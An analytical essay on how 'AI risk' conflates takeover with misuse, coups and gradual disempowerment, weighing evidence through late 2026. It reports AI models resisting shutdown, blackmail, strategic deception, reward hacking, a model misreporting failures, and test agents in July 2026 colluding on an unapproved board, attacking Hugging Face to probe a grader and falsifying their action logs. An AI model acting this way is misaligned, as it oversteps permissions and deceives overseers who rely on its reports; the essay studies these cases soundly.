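Their practical advice could still be right. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Researchers who study different dangers can share conferences, teams and a broad name for their field, provided that anyone who makes a claim or gives a probability says which danger it concerns.

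### A 90 percent chance of what?

In early 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sent out an issue of his Alignment Newsletter titled "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists". (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.) It summarized interviews with four people who were fairly optimistic about AI: the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson, and Shah himself. Shah wrote that even without extra work by longtermists, there was around a 90 percent chance that AI "would not cause x-risk" (existential risk).

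Shah's original estimate was narrower. AI Impacts, a research group, had interviewed him on 6 August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its summary gave an "extremely rough" 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", that is, by pursuing goals that conflict with ours. Shah had asked for a note in the transcript saying that he was considering only this kind of risk. Another account of the interview went further than the newsletter, reporting that he gave a 90 percent chance of AI systems being "safe".

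These versions can all be right only if coups, engineered plagues and the other routes add almost nothing to the 10 percent chance of extinction by a hostile AI. When someone made much the same point to Shah online, he answered that the narrow wording was the best one, and that he might have said 80 or 95 percent on a different day.

Shah expected developers to get clear warnings before an AI turned on people, and to fix the problem. In the comments on the newsletter, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether longtermists should therefore work on other problems, and Shah said yes. Dai added that some existential risks would ruin the long-term future without killing everyone soon, and Shah agreed that, all else equal, these seemed more likely. Dai concluded that the title must have meant "some forms of AI risk", and suggested that Shah make clear he was optimistic only about "certain types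 of AI safety problems".

Shah didn't accept this. He said he was optimistic about all the types of risk that people had proposed, including the philosophical ones, although recent conversations had made him less optimistic about races between developers. He also observed that AI Impacts had looked for people to interview who were skeptical of AI risk, and that all four seemed to have independently argued against the same thing, a technical accident in which an AI works against people. He considered this "pretty strong evidence" that people now understand "AI risk" to mean such an accident.

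Dai thought the interviewers might have phrased their questions in a way that invited that reading. He listed four possible explanations: the interviewees used the term more narrowly than he did, they had overlooked other dangers, they had considered them and found them not worth addressing, or they were worried about them but the interviews never got to them. Shah chose a combination of the last two. Christiano replied that when the interviewers asked why AI risk was worth working on, he had talked almost entirely about alignment, because that was his own work and he had a strong view of its cost-effectiveness. So saying little about other dangers didn't mean he thought they were small.

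Matthew Barnett, another commenter, wanted to reserve "AI risk" for technical accidents. He feared that a broader term would become a buzzword, encourage journalists to write about the Terminator, and suggest that all efforts to reduce AI risk were equally worthwhile. Dai replied that the Terminator is itself a story about a technical accident, if an unrealistic one, so the narrow definition wouldn't exclude it. In the earliest careful use of "AI risk" Dai could find, Luke Muehlhauser defined it as "the risk of AI-caused extinction" and didn't mention accidents. Dai compared Barnett's proposal to defining "apple" as "red apple". Barnett said that Dai had mostly convinced him.

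Shah and Barnett also had opposite impressions of what outsiders think. Shah expected most listeners to think "AI risk" meant an AI with goals of its own. In Barnett's experience, outsiders usually assume the danger is neither technical nor accidental. Neither had a survey, but if two people who regularly discuss AI risk disagree this much about how listeners understand them, some of those listeners must be misunderstanding them.

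The 90 percent figure certainly covered more in the newsletter than in the interview. One of Shah's main reasons for optimism was that "nobody wants to build unaligned AI". That is a good reason to expect people to fix an AI that turns on them, but it doesn't make a coup less likely, because the people staging a coup want it to happen. Someone who read only the newsletter would therefore have seen a broad conclusion supported mostly by arguments for a narrower one.

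Shah still did not equivocate by the four-part test. When Dai questioned him, he openly accepted the broad claim, and he had a separate reason for it. He expected social coordination to deal with the other dangers, as it had with past problems. That reason is rather weak, and it was also hard to tell how confident he was about those dangers. Elsewhere he said that he could put the chance of existential disasters in which no AI works against people above 90 percent or near zero, depending on what counts as humanity's "actual" values.

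### From present harm to takeover

Loose use of "AI risk" can make takeover look either more or less probable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories of its sentence about extinction. The sentence doesn't mention takeover, though journalists often treat the signatures as support for the view that AI may take over. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), refers to a "broad spectrum" of risks and says that the aim is to open up discussion of the most severe ones. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, described "numerous pathways" to disaster, including bioweapons that people create with AI.

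A person who feared an engineered plague and thought robot rebellions were silly could therefore have signed. The statement makes a single claim without arguing for it, so it doesn't equivocate. The mistake is to cite it as support for a particular route. MIRI comes close to this by quoting the statement immediately after predicting that smarter-than-human AI will bring catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 is more specific about the technology. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its reasons include people's economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties, threats to national security, and extinction. It is fair to combine these reasons, because all the harms would come from the same technology and the same ban would prevent them.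 But someone could sign the statement out of concern for jobs alone, so the number of signatures can't show how many people expect a takeover.

*The Problem* also uses one piece of evidence that only partly fits its claim. To show that scientists are increasingly alarmed about superintelligence, it quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that "ASL-4", a level on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capabilities, could arrive between 2025 and 2028. MIRI explains that one sign of ASL-4 would be an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down indefinitely, which is relevant to takeover. Another would be that AI had become the main source of national security risk in some major area, which could happen through an obedient hacking tool. Amodei's forecast was therefore partly about misuse. MIRI has plenty of other arguments for takeover, though, and its case would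 be only slightly weaker without the quotation.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks more important evidence. Barnett, who argued with Dai about definitions, founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, with Erdil and Besiroglu. They write that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They want to answer, but complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to", so they chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as the closest thing to one.

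Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives AI systems strange drives that only partly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and his co-authors list the evidence for this in the book's online appendix:

- a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and scheming
- several models that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed
- another Claude model that regularly cheated on programming tasks
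- the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update
- chatbots that drove users to delusion or suicide

Barnett and his co-authors reply that these behaviours are rare and are human failings rather than alien ones. They also see "a huge difference" between admitting that AI poses specific risks and concluding that it will almost certainly kill everyone.

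They are right about that difference, since a chatbot flattering people is very different from an AI conquering them. But the developers presumably wanted none of the listed behaviours, so each is some evidence for the third step in MIRI's argument, that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they want. None of them shows that an AI could defeat humanity. The point about human failings is also weaker than it looks, because a superintelligence with the motives of an ambitious human dictator could still be very dangerous.

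Other present harms don't support even the third step. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write phishing messages, or a firm replaces its clerks with software, the AI is doing what its user wants. Bias is less clear, because a company may not have intended its hiring program to reject women. But the program has probably copied a pattern in old hiring decisions, which is poor evidence that it has aims of its own. All of these harms are good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't support the case for takeover.

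The complaint that there is no standard argument is accurate, but a standard argument is hard to produce when people fear different things. Barnett and his co-authors chose the extinction argument and left out gradual disempowerment, which could happen without AIs having alien drives and seems the more natural objection to a company that automates jobs. Even a complete refutation of Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't show that Mechanize's work is harmless, and Barnett and his co-authors don't say that it would.

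People who warn can also retreat when challenged. *Levels of Doom* describes a speaker who is really worried about extinction but argues about existential risk, which includes disempowerment and is easier to defend. A longer retreat would end at "AI could be harmful", which nobody denies. The essay doesn't name anyone who retreats this way, and some people who hold the modest position started there. In his interview, Gleave said that he found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing, and gave only about a 10 percent chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI would claim. He supported safety work anyway, because some organizations were trying to build AGI and their success would transform the world. He thought this justified some effort to make sure that people used AGI well.

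### Whether the blurring is deliberate

Some insiders suspect a political motive. In an online discussion of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a commenter accused people who worry about existential risk of "actively trying to equivocate" between it and other harms because this wins them support on the political left. As examples, the commenter said that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, had argued that near-term and long-term harms were the same, and that an article for the AI Safety Fundamentals course had listed about a dozen left-wing concerns before takeover. The commenter also said that the American executive order on AI was largely about discrimination and bias, and that safety staff at OpenAI had blurred existential safety with "brand safety", or keeping the product from embarrassing the company, because this gave them more influence.

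The commenter supplied no links or quotations, though they offered to find some. Listing bias before takeover isn't the same as arguing from one to the other, and an executive order reflects the wishes of many people besides safety advocates. The accusation about OpenAI is the hardest for an outsider to check. It would also be the most serious if true, because a manager who approved a larger "safety" team to stop a chatbot from swearing might really be paying for research on superintelligence.

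Another commenter agreed that some of the blurring was a bid for power, but offered "a less sinister explanation". A researcher who thinks alignment may be important needs an experiment to run, but nobody can test a takeover directly. The researcher therefore studies something similar in a toy environment or a small model, then cites the long-term danger to explain why the experiment matters. Psychologists do the same when they try to understand the mind by testing twenty undergraduates. Other academics know how to read such papers. But researchers have unusual power inside AI organizations, so the habit spreads to people who don't know how to read them, and a company can end up with a "long-term safety" team that works mostly on short-term problems.

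This seems plausible, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify an assumption that such papers can leave out, which is that today's systems are similar enough to future ones for experiments on them to bear on future catastrophes. How likely that is varies from case to case. A researcher who states the assumption is making an ordinary argument by analogy, which readers can judge for themselves. Without it, readers may take a misbehaving toy model for a small-scale version of a takeover. That inference is equally weak whether the researcher left the assumption out for political reasons or was following the customs of the field.

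### Naming the dangers separately

A speaker can distinguish the dangers in a few extra words, so that a listener can accept either claim and reject the other. Häggström quotes Hinton, who thinks the chance of machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Hinton immediately adds that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

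MIRI also keeps lesser harms separate from takeover when it proposes an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and chain of command that governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects. The main purpose is to prevent extinction, but MIRI points out that the same arrangements would help with "limited AI mishaps", such as bots spreading misinformation during a health emergency. It says openly that it hopes this will attract people who wouldn't support a full ban. MIRI is using the lesser harms to win political support, and clearly not as evidence of a takeover.

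In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how the company wants them to think and behave. It names a global takeover among the worst outcomes, either by AI systems that go rogue or by a group of people who use AI to seize power illegitimately. The constitution says this group could include Anthropic's employees or the company itself.

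## Do the abilities AI lacks matter for danger to society?

Anthropic's constitution warns against seizures of power by rogue AI systems and by people using AI. Rogue systems would need aims of their own and the skill to defeat people who resisted them, whereas human plotters would need systems that followed orders. If AI lacks some ability, that may prevent a takeover by rogue systems without hindering the plotters.

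Many people accept that AI lacks some of the abilities on LeCun's list, or continual learning, which others add to the list. They disagree about whether the lack of these abilities protects society from harms other than a takeover.

### What each route would need

The table compares five routes to catastrophe by what each would need from AI. "Own goals" are aims that neither developers nor users gave the system, and "long autonomous work" means working for days or weeks without supervision. The table includes wide deployment and obedience, which aren't abilities in the usual sense, because some routes depend on them more than on intelligence. The entries are rough judgements, and several are open to dispute.

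| Route | Own goals | Long autonomous work | Continual learning | Lasting memory | Wide deployment | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | essential | essential | probably essential | essential | helpful | an obstacle |
| Mass-casualty misuse | unnecessary | helpful | unnecessary | helpful | unnecessary | essential |
| Coup with obedient AI | unnecessary | essential | helpful | helpful | essential in the armed forces | essential |
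| Gradual disempowerment | unnecessary | essential | disputed | essential | essential | helpful |
| Erosion of shared knowledge | unnecessary | unnecessary | unnecessary | helpful | essential | unnecessary |

AI takeover would require more abilities than other harms to society, because AI agents would have to do everything themselves while people tried to stop them. They would need their own goals, unless somebody told them to seize power and keep it. They would probably also need continual learning, though agents far better than people at planning might succeed before they had to learn anything new.

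When someone tries to use AI to cause mass casualties, they supply the goal, and one copy of a model may be enough. They can also keep notes, repeat failed experiments and decide what to try next. But the model has to comply, either because it has no safeguards or because the user has got around them.

To replace soldiers in a coup, machines must be able to hold a building or patrol a city for days. The army or police must also have enough of them, although plotters might secretly build their own force. An ability to learn would help the machines against resisters who improvised, but human officers could do some of the learning and issue new orders.

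Gradual disempowerment requires AI in most workplaces and government offices. The systems would have to do whole jobs and remember details for months, such as a customer's complaint. Obedience makes gradual disempowerment more likely, because firms and governments more readily hand work to systems that do what they ask. The table's entry for continual learning is the hardest to fill in.

Shared knowledge erodes when people lose a common way of finding out what is true. This could happen if fakes were everywhere, or if each person's chatbot confirmed what they already believed. A model with no memory of past conversations can cause this if enough people use it, though one with memory could tailor its flattery to each user. This is probably the least certain route to a catastrophe, because people have lived with rumour and propaganda for centuries, and the damage might become catastrophic only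 in combination with something else, such as a pandemic.

### What a fixed model could do

In every route to societal harm except takeover, people can supply some of the abilities AI lacks. This is the main reason to think that the lack of those abilities doesn't protect society much.

Even if a model's abilities never changed after its release, a government could run ten million copies of it. Each copy could read a citizen's messages, look for signs of dissent and enter the result in a database, and it wouldn't matter if the copy forgot the messages a second later. Secret police used to need thousands of officers to open letters and listen to telephone calls.

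An insurance company could use the same model to process claims. When the rules changed, one employee could rewrite the instructions for every copy. Companies can also redesign a job so that it involves less learning, much as Skorburg expects them to rebuild work around AI. A small group that controlled the model could use it to do the work of a huge staff of clerks, analysts and programmers, without relying on people who might resign or talk to journalists.

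The argument that people can supply the abilities AI lacks is strongest when only a few people are needed and they are willing. Members of a terrorist cell or a junta, for example, will do the remembering and planning themselves. The argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because nobody needs them. If AI can't learn on the job, people are still needed to do the learning, and they can ask for wages and go on strike.

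How much this protects everyone else depends on how many such people employers need. If they need only a few, those few might have a lot of leverage, as air traffic controllers do, but use it only to raise their own pay.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem" for anyone who wants to replace workers with LLMs. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to make them tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, language-only tasks, but it bothered him more that they stayed at five. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked, while he could improve a model only by rewriting its instructions.

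He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing notes for the next student. Nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

Patel concluded that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped completely. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had told him that even then, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate it within five years.

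Patel was writing about AI's economic value, but his argument also bears on gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to outcompete people in nearly every role. A system that can't learn on the job might never replace much more than a minority of office workers. If most office workers keep their jobs, they also keep their leverage over employers and the state. But his estimate still leaves room for other kinds of harm. Losing even 20 percent of white-collar jobs would be a severe shock, and on Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, such shocks leave a society less able to survive the next one.

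In reply to Patel, a commenter who mentioned having written *AI 2027* (a scenario of rapid AI progress) suggested that developers could approximate continual learning by training the model a little more every week, and eventually every day, on new data, including data from its work. The commenter called this "janky" but thought better methods would follow within months.

Retraining would help employers more than it would help AI agents trying to take control. A company hardly cares whether its software improves while it works or in a training run at the end of the week. Agents fighting for control couldn't wait that long, and they would need the developers they were fighting to run the training, unless they had already captured the computers. Supplying the missing ability through retraining could therefore make gradual disempowerment much more likely without making takeover much more likely.

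External memory is another substitute. A programming agent such as Claude Code can condense a long session into a written summary and carry on from there. Patel thought such summaries would be brittle outside software. Even in programming, Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. His objection is strong for skills that people can't put into words, but weaker for work that already depends on written records, such as handling insurance claims, where a new employee also starts by reading the file.

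Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, agreed that mass automation of white-collar work would need further progress, but doubted that learning was the main obstacle. He thought AI was worse than people at judging whether it had done something well, and that it learned less from each attempt. Both were differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He wrote that on most useful tasks, AI failed for other reasons, such as getting confused. This makes continual learning less important, but it doesn't by itself make jobs more or less secure, because the other shortcomings also protect workers while they last.

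In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler called the whole complaint a "Skill Issue", meaning that the limits exist only for people who don't fully use the tools. Even if that is true, most employers don't fully use the tools either, and their workers benefit from this underuse.

Developers were paying for practice environments in which models rehearsed particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In a passage that *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces, Patel later argued that either models would soon learn on the job, which would make the rehearsals pointless, or they wouldn't, in which case AGI was not imminent. This is a good argument about AGI, but a company could train a model separately for bookkeeping, tax returns and customer service, and displace workers in all three without AGI.

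He never thought the protection would last. Once AI can learn on the job, its copies can pool what they learn, so that one system in effect learns every job at once. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this ability would come gradually and might take another five to ten years to reach human level. The commenter who proposed retraining had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because they expected AI to speed up AI research.

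There is now some evidence for that reason. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Faster progress in general also doesn't guarantee progress on continual learning.

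### Evidence from 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid work without getting to know the client. It consists of 240 real projects by freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the index, half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

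The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index appeared in October 2025, and on 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each project is separate, so an agent can't benefit from earlier work for the same client. The rise is good evidence, then, that a lot of paid work doesn't depend on continual learning. The index doesn't test the jobs Patel had in mind, in which an employee becomes more useful over six months.

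In the July tests, a second agent also inspected the files as a demanding client would and sent the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. This outside check partly makes up for the poor self-checking that Greenblatt described.

One measure relevant to long autonomous work is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task on which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every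 3.6 months.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

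The tasks may also be tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80 percent reliability. The projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR also found weaknesses in judgement in its own tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The horizons are therefore fairly strong evidence that AI can work alone on well-defined projects, but much weaker evidence that it could run a department.

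The premise that AI outcompetes people in nearly every role still looked false in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round that included newer models, none of which met the standard.

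The models were notably weak at picking up patterns from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's graphic style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. This supports Patel, because learning a firm's style from examples is a small part of learning on the job. But Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Work can pass to AI in this way, one task at a time, before AI can replace any whole employee.

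Employment figures show whether AI is already displacing people. Three studies from 2026 give a mixed picture for the young:

- At Stanford University, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their paper nevertheless begins *No Widespread Displacement*.
- The Banque de France, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number of workers.
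- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Freelancers have no employer to protect them, so AI's effects may show up sooner in their market. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to LLMs. Education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one. These workers seem to have lost some bargaining power even where clients kept hiring. *Work at the Frontier*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork, is more positive,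 finding larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI, though both companies profit from such projects.

A 7 percent fall in demand or a shortage of first jobs is consistent with AI displacing some workers even though it lacks continual learning. Both fall far short of the near-total replacement that gradual disempowerment requires.

### An example in figures

Suppose that over some period there is a 6 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe by another route. These figures are invented. If we count only the first catastrophe in each future, so that no future is counted twice, then out of 1,000 possible futures the first catastrophe is a takeover in 60 and another kind in 40, and the remaining 900 have neither.

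Now suppose somebody proves that no takeover will happen. That eliminates 60 futures and leaves 940, of which 40 still end in catastrophe:

40 ÷ 940 ≈ 4.3 percent.

The answer is slightly above 4 percent because the same 40 futures are now a larger share of those that remain. The calculation assumes that the proof is irrelevant to the other routes, which may be wrong. If the proof relies on AI's lack of continual learning, that lack might also prevent other catastrophes.

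Suppose 10 of the 40 futures involve mass-casualty misuse, 10 a coup, 15 gradual disempowerment and 5 a collapse of shared knowledge. Suppose also that without continual learning, a coup is half as likely and gradual disempowerment a quarter as likely, while the other two are unaffected. Then on average 10 + 5 + 3.75 + 5 = 23.75 futures out of 940 end in catastrophe, or about 2.5 percent.

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe |
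|---|---|
| Every route remains possible | 10% |
| No takeover, other routes unchanged | 4.3% |
| No takeover, gradual disempowerment a quarter as likely, coups half as likely | 2.5% |
| No takeover, every other route a tenth as likely | 0.4% |

On these figures, a skeptic arguing from "no takeover" to "less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe" would have to show that AI's lack of the ability also removes more than three quarters of the danger from other routes. AI would also have to lack the ability for the whole period. If the figures cover twenty years and AI becomes able to learn on the job in the seventh, the proof covers only the first six.

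### When obedience lowers one risk and raises another

The argument against takeover may instead be that AI agents won't seize power because they do what people tell them. *Misalignment or misuse?*, by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, explains why such obedience could make other dangers worse. An AGI that reliably served its operators would have no reason to seize power for itself, but the operators could use it to dominate everyone else. A disobedient AGI would be much less useful to them, since a plan with many steps fails if it starts pursuing something else halfway through.

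The techniques that make AI obedient work for almost anyone who can apply them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between a model's answers, and developers use those choices to train it. A dictator's engineers could do the same with different people making the choices. They could also start with a model that somebody else had trained to refuse harmful requests, because a little further training can undo the refusals.

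Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inevitable. If an AI served everyone's interests, not only its owners', it would have nobody to oppress. The conflict also depends on whether the AI's goals change whenever its operators' wishes do. AI safety researchers often want people to be able to correct a system after deployment, since its original goals may contain mistakes. But whoever controls those corrections can also give the system worse goals.

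A lack of goals could have the same double effect. A future AGI that was less of an agent would be less likely to take over, but it could not resist misuse on its own initiative. An AGI with a firm and lasting aim of refusing to help tyrants would probably succeed, because it would be more capable than they are. This argument is harder to apply to today's AI agents. They are easier to trick than plain chatbots because they offer attackers more openings, and they can carry out a harmful instruction by themselves. At present, making AI more of an agent may increase both dangers.

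Still, AI with no will of its own could be dangerous, because a would-be dictator would like to have an obedient army. In the invented example, suppose obedience eliminated takeover but doubled the danger of misuse and of a coup. Then 20 + 20 + 15 + 5 = 60 of the 940 futures would be catastrophic, or about 6.4 percent. That is lower than the original 10 percent, so obedience would be worth having, but it is about one and a half times the 4.3 percent we get by simply subtracting takeover.

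Slowing the race between developers or requiring outsiders to assess a system before its release should reduce both dangers. Publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) is harder to judge. It might raise the risk of an engineered plague but lower the risk of a coup, because wide release makes it harder for a small group to have the only powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide release.

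## How far the evidence supports the narrow claim about today's agents

AI agents might not take over because they never act outside what people have authorised them to do (the obedience claim), or because they couldn't take over even if they tried (the incapacity claim). If either claim is true, agents won't take over, except that obedient agents could still seize power if somebody ordered them to. Liron was reassured by the obedience claim, and LeCun by the incapacity claim.

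By late 2026 the obedience claim was false as a general statement about AI agents. The incapacity claim was probably still true, but most of the direct evidence for it came from older models.

### What 19 studies of older models can show

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) conducted the most systematic review of the laboratory evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. It appeared in October but covers systems available up to mid-2025. They used published theories of how an AI system might escape control to list eight properties such a system would need. They then chose 19 studies that had tested for these properties and graded the quality of the tests.

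They graded three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test with public questions may not, for instance, because a model may have memorized them. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. Talking people into a bad decision under time pressure is only one part of persuasion. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

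Three of the researchers scored each test separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. If a test was inadequate in any of the three ways, they called its evidence "speculative". If it mostly warranted caution, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result supported it. They used "highly" instead of "weakly" only if the test did well on most counts. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 gradings in total.

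| Property | Meaning | For | Against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | planning and acting without supervision | 3 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 | 1 | speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | learning a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | weakly plausible |
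| Reward hacking | exploiting flaws in how developers score it | 2 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 | 3 | weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | creating false beliefs to get something | 6 | 1 | weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, which points towards the danger but is of low quality. It does not mean that loss of control is improbable. They did not calculate a combined figure from the eight properties, because nobody has shown that a system with all of them could escape control.

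They blame the low grades mainly on the tests, not on models failing them. None of the 25 gradings gave full marks for external validity. That may never change for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could spread.

The studies give some evidence against the obedience claim. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in crises where they faced being shut down, and found models that acted to preserve themselves. But the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the models may have been treating them as puzzles to solve. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a model behaved differently when it thought nobody was monitoring it, but the effect shrank considerably when the researchers stopped telling the model that its values were under threat.

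A few of the results directly support the incapacity claim. Black and colleagues found that models did not meet the requirements for replication, and Phuong and colleagues found that they mostly failed at stealth. The other studies give the claim little support, because agents may be able to do something even when good evidence that they can is scarce.

The sample probably leans towards alarming results, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking findings attract more attention than null ones. Three of the six reviewers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Given both facts, a reader would expect a less modest verdict than the one the reviewers reached.

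### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents misbehaved outside the laboratory as well. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

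The trouble usually started when the test's designers accidentally gave agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for other ways to pass and soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated grader would reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check for how answers were reached, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

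The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. This refutes the obedience claim for the agents of July 2026. Some also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Agents falsified small parts of the record of their actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. Newport blames the incident on careless laboratories, and he may be right, but an agent can exceed its authority whether or not its developers were careless.

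The test does not show that AI agents in general are disobedient. Most of the agents never used the message board, and those that did came from several models, including an unreleased one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Products on sale may behave differently.

It is harder to tell what the incident shows about incapacity. The agents were trying to get a passing grade. METR describes no attempt to gain lasting power over people, and the activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Since the agents never tried to take over, we don't know whether they would have failed. But the incident undermines one argument for incapacity, that agents can't keep a shared plan going for longer than any one of them lasts. These agents divided up the work, handed it on to newcomers and developed rules for coordinating it. One of them issued about a tenth of all the assignments during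 the periods when it was active.

Three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They delegated much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", so the counts are approximate. The conclusion that agents knowingly overstepped does not depend on whether 600 or 800 did.

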